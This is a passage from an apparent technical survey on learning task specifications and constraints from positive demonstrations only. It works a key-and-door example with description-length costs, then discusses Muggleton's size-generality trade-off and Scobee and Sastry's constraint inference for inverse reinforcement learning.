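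For the key-and-door task, suppose the prices are as follows:

- Each subformula costs 4 bits. This is enough to choose one of 16 possibilities, which covers the four symbols and all the operators.
- The memorising formula costs 8 bits for each different trace it lists, or 2 bits for each of the four steps.
- Each demonstration costs log₂ N bits, where N is the number of traces the formula allows.

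"True" counts as a single symbol, so it takes 4 bits plus 8 for each demonstration. G ¬l takes 12 bits plus 6.34 for each demonstration, and the task formula takes 40 plus 4.64. The memorising formula takes 8m + m log₂ m bits for m different demonstrations. The table gives the totals at the points where the formula with the smallest total changes, assuming all the demonstrations are different.

| Demonstrations | Memorising formula | true | G ¬l | Task formula | Winner |
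|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 12.0 | 18.3 | 44.6 | memorising formula |
| 2 | 18.0 | 20.0 | 24.7 | 49.3 | memorising formula |
| 3 | 28.8 | 28.0 | 31.0 | 53.9 | true |
| 4 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 37.4 | 58.6 | true |
| 5 | 51.6 | 44.0 | 43.7 | 63.2 | G ¬l |
| 16 | 192.0 | 132.0 | 113.4 | 114.3 | G ¬l |
| 17 | 205.5 | 140.0 | 119.8 | 118.9 | task formula |

The learner never selects the other five combinations of the task's clauses. With one or two demonstrations, a list of the demonstrations scores better than any rule. From the third onwards, the list scores worse than "true", so the learner switches from the list, the most specific formula, to "true", the most general. It then keeps G ¬l from the fifth demonstration to the 16th, and during that time it would accept a robot that stands still in an empty cell.

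Penalising formula length stops the learner from memorising the demonstrations, but until there are enough of them, it also brings back the trivial and weak formulas that specificity was supposed to exclude. With three demonstrations, "true" still scores better than the task formula, because the task formula takes 36 more bits to write down and the evidence favours it by only 10 bits.

The result depends heavily on how many bits are assigned to each subformula. At 2 bits, the task formula has the lowest total from the ninth demonstration onwards. At 8 bits, it never does while the demonstrations are all different. After all 25 successful traces, its total is 196.1 bits, compared with 182.5 for G ¬l. Using fewer bits to refer to the right clauses makes a larger difference. If the learner already has a list of the task's three clauses, it needs only 3 bits to name one of the eight combinations.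 The task formula's total is then 7.6 bits after one demonstration, which is already lower than the memorising formula's.

Repeated demonstrations also change the outcome. If the fourth run repeats one of the first three, the memorising formula lists nothing new and needs only 30.3 bits, compared with 36 for "true". Favouring the memorising formula makes sense if the demonstrator draws runs at random, since repeats are more likely in a small language. But a person who has a favourite way of doing the task would mislead the learner.

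### Muggleton's trade-off between size and generality

Muggleton's *Learning from Positive Data* (1996) derives the same trade-off for any kind of hypothesis, including grammars and logic programs. He looks for a compromise between the language of all sentences, which has a compact description, and the language of only the examples, which has a complex one.

His learner knows two probability distributions. One is the prior over hypotheses, and the other is a distribution over all instances, whether or not they belong to the target. Let sz(H) be minus the natural logarithm of the prior probability of a hypothesis H, so that less probable hypotheses count as larger. Let g(H), its generality, be the probability that a random instance belongs to H. If the teacher draws m examples at random from the target, then for any H that fits them:

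ln p(H | examples) = m ln(1/g(H)) − sz(H) + a constant

The constant is the same for every hypothesis. The first term favours specific hypotheses and grows with the number of examples, while the size penalty stays fixed. In the key-and-door task, g(H) is N/256. Converting the formula to bits and using the values above for sz(H) gives the same ranking as the table.

Muggleton also proves a bound on the error, which is the probability that a random instance belongs to either the target or the learned hypothesis but not both. The error therefore includes overgeneralization as well as memorisation. The i-th most probable hypothesis has a prior probability proportional to 1/i². After m examples, the learner considers only about the 0.6m most probable hypotheses and returns the one that maximises the formula above. If none of them fits, it memorises the examples. Its expected error is at most (2.33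 + 2 ln m)/m, compared with (1.51 + 2 ln m)/m for a similar learner that also sees negative examples. At 100 examples, the bounds are 11.5% and 10.7%, so the lack of negative examples raises the bound only slightly.

This is consistent with Gold's theorem, which concerns exact identification. Muggleton asks only for a low average error over random examples and targets drawn from the learner's own prior. A target with a very low prior probability can still take a long time to learn, as the task formula does in the table. He considers the assumption that the learner knows the right prior the more worrying of the two, and leaves the effect of a wrong prior to further research.

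The theorem also assumes that each hypothesis contains at most half of all instances, weighted by probability. In the key-and-door task, this would exclude "true" and F d before learning begins, since they allow 100% and 68% of traces. Muggleton considers the restriction mild because the complement of a large concept is always small and could be learned instead, but a learner that has only successful demonstrations has no examples of the complement.

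Muggleton tested the idea with Progol4.2, a program that learns logical rules, on animal classification, illegal chess positions and a small English grammar. He gave it between 5 and 1,280 examples and measured its accuracy on 10,000 others. Accuracy was always above the theoretical minimum. For animals and grammar, Progol needed fewer examples when they were all positive than when they were mixed, and for chess it needed more. With animals, accuracy sometimes fell as examples were added. Muggleton attributes this to the kind of switching shown in the table, where more examples allow a larger theory, which can be more general than the one it replaces.

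Progol estimates g(H) instead of calculating it exactly. It generates s random instances, counts the number h that belong to H, and uses (h + 1)/(s + 2) as the estimate. The same method would work for LTLf formulas when counting their traces takes too long. It also weakens the preference for formulas that memorise the demonstrations, because the estimate can't fall below 1/(s + 2). Once a formula is so narrow that none of the random traces satisfy it, making it narrower doesn't lower the estimate any further.

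### Forbidding whatever the demonstrator avoided

The same problem arises without temporal logic in constraint inference, where the learner already knows the goal and has to find out what the demonstrator must avoid. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the learner has a model of the environment and a reward, such as one that favours short paths. The more reward a path earns, the more probable it is. Forbidding a cell or an action removes some paths and makes the remaining ones more probable, so the best constraints remove the most probability without excluding a demonstration. If all paths earned the same reward, this criterion would be the size principle.

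With no limit on the constraints, the best answer is to forbid every combination of state and action that does not occur in the demonstrations. How bad this is depends on how specific each constraint can be. In the key-and-door task, the only symbol that never occurs is lava, so a learner that can forbid a symbol only at all steps finds G ¬l, which is correct. If the learner can instead forbid a symbol at a particular step, it allows only the two symbols that the demonstrations contain at each step, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 traces. Only nine of these complete the task, and it rejects 16 other traces that do. One of the allowed traces is "e e e e", since no ban on single steps can require the robot to reach the door.

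Scobee and Sastry describe three ways to avoid forbidding too much. A designer can restrict the learner to a library of plausible constraints. The learner can penalise large sets of constraints, but the number of sets to compare grows exponentially. They choose the third option, which adds one constraint at a time:

1. Find the single constraint that removes the most remaining probability without excluding a demonstration.
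2. Calculate how much closer it brings the predicted paths to the demonstrated ones. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same.
3. If the improvement is above a chosen threshold, keep the constraint and repeat. Otherwise, stop.

The stopping rule doesn't use the probability of the whole set of demonstrations, because that probability changes with the number of demonstrations even when the behaviour is the same. Choosing constraints one by one isn't always optimal, but the chosen set always removes at least 63% of the probability that the best set of the same size would remove.

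Scobee and Sastry tested the method on a 9-by-9 grid. The learner inferred more false constraints when the threshold was lower and fewer when it had more demonstrations. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predicted paths matched the demonstrations closely even though many of the constraints were false, so a close match did not show that the learner had found the right rules. A threshold of 0.1 worked well when there were enough demonstrations.

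They then recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The learner found the obstacle but also forbade three cells where there was nothing to avoid. It missed some of the obstacle's cells, although the constraints it found made people unlikely to enter those cells. Lowering the threshold would have marked them too, but might have added more false constraints.

The learner also missed a real constraint in the grid, a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right, so nobody would have wanted to make that move anyway, and its absence from the demonstrations was no evidence of a ban. The same reasoning protects the learner from some accidental rules. Under random sampling, 30 key-and-door demonstrations without waiting at the key favour a ban on waiting there by about 19,000 to 1. If the learner instead knows that the demonstrator likes short routes,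 and expects waiting in only 1% of runs, the same demonstrations favour the ban by (1/0.99)³⁰, or 1.35 to 1. If the learner expects half of runs to take a shortcut through lava, 30 demonstrations that avoid it favour a ban on lava by 2³⁰, or about a billion to 1.

This protection depends on how accurate the assumed reward is. If the demonstrator avoids a corridor because it is noisy, but the assumed reward covers only distance, the learner will probably conclude that the corridor is forbidden.

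Later methods also need something to stop them from forbidding too much. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) describes the usual aim as finding the smallest set of constraints that makes the demonstrations most probable. It also describes an alternative in which the learner estimates the probability that each action is safe, where "safe" means within the range of what the expert does. A harmless action that the expert never takes therefore looks unsafe, so the learner can still memorise the demonstrations, though less strictly.

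*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) compares the expert with a second agent that tries to maximise its reward under the current constraint. A classifier then learns to separate the states the agent visits from those the expert visits, and this classifier becomes the new constraint. Nothing in the training data leads the classifier to forbid a state that neither of them visits. The method can also combine several tasks with different rewards, which should help to distinguish habits from constraints. For example, someone fetching a key in a hurry never waits beside it, but might well wait there in a task that involves meeting a colleague, and a constraint shared by both tasks could not then forbid waiting there.
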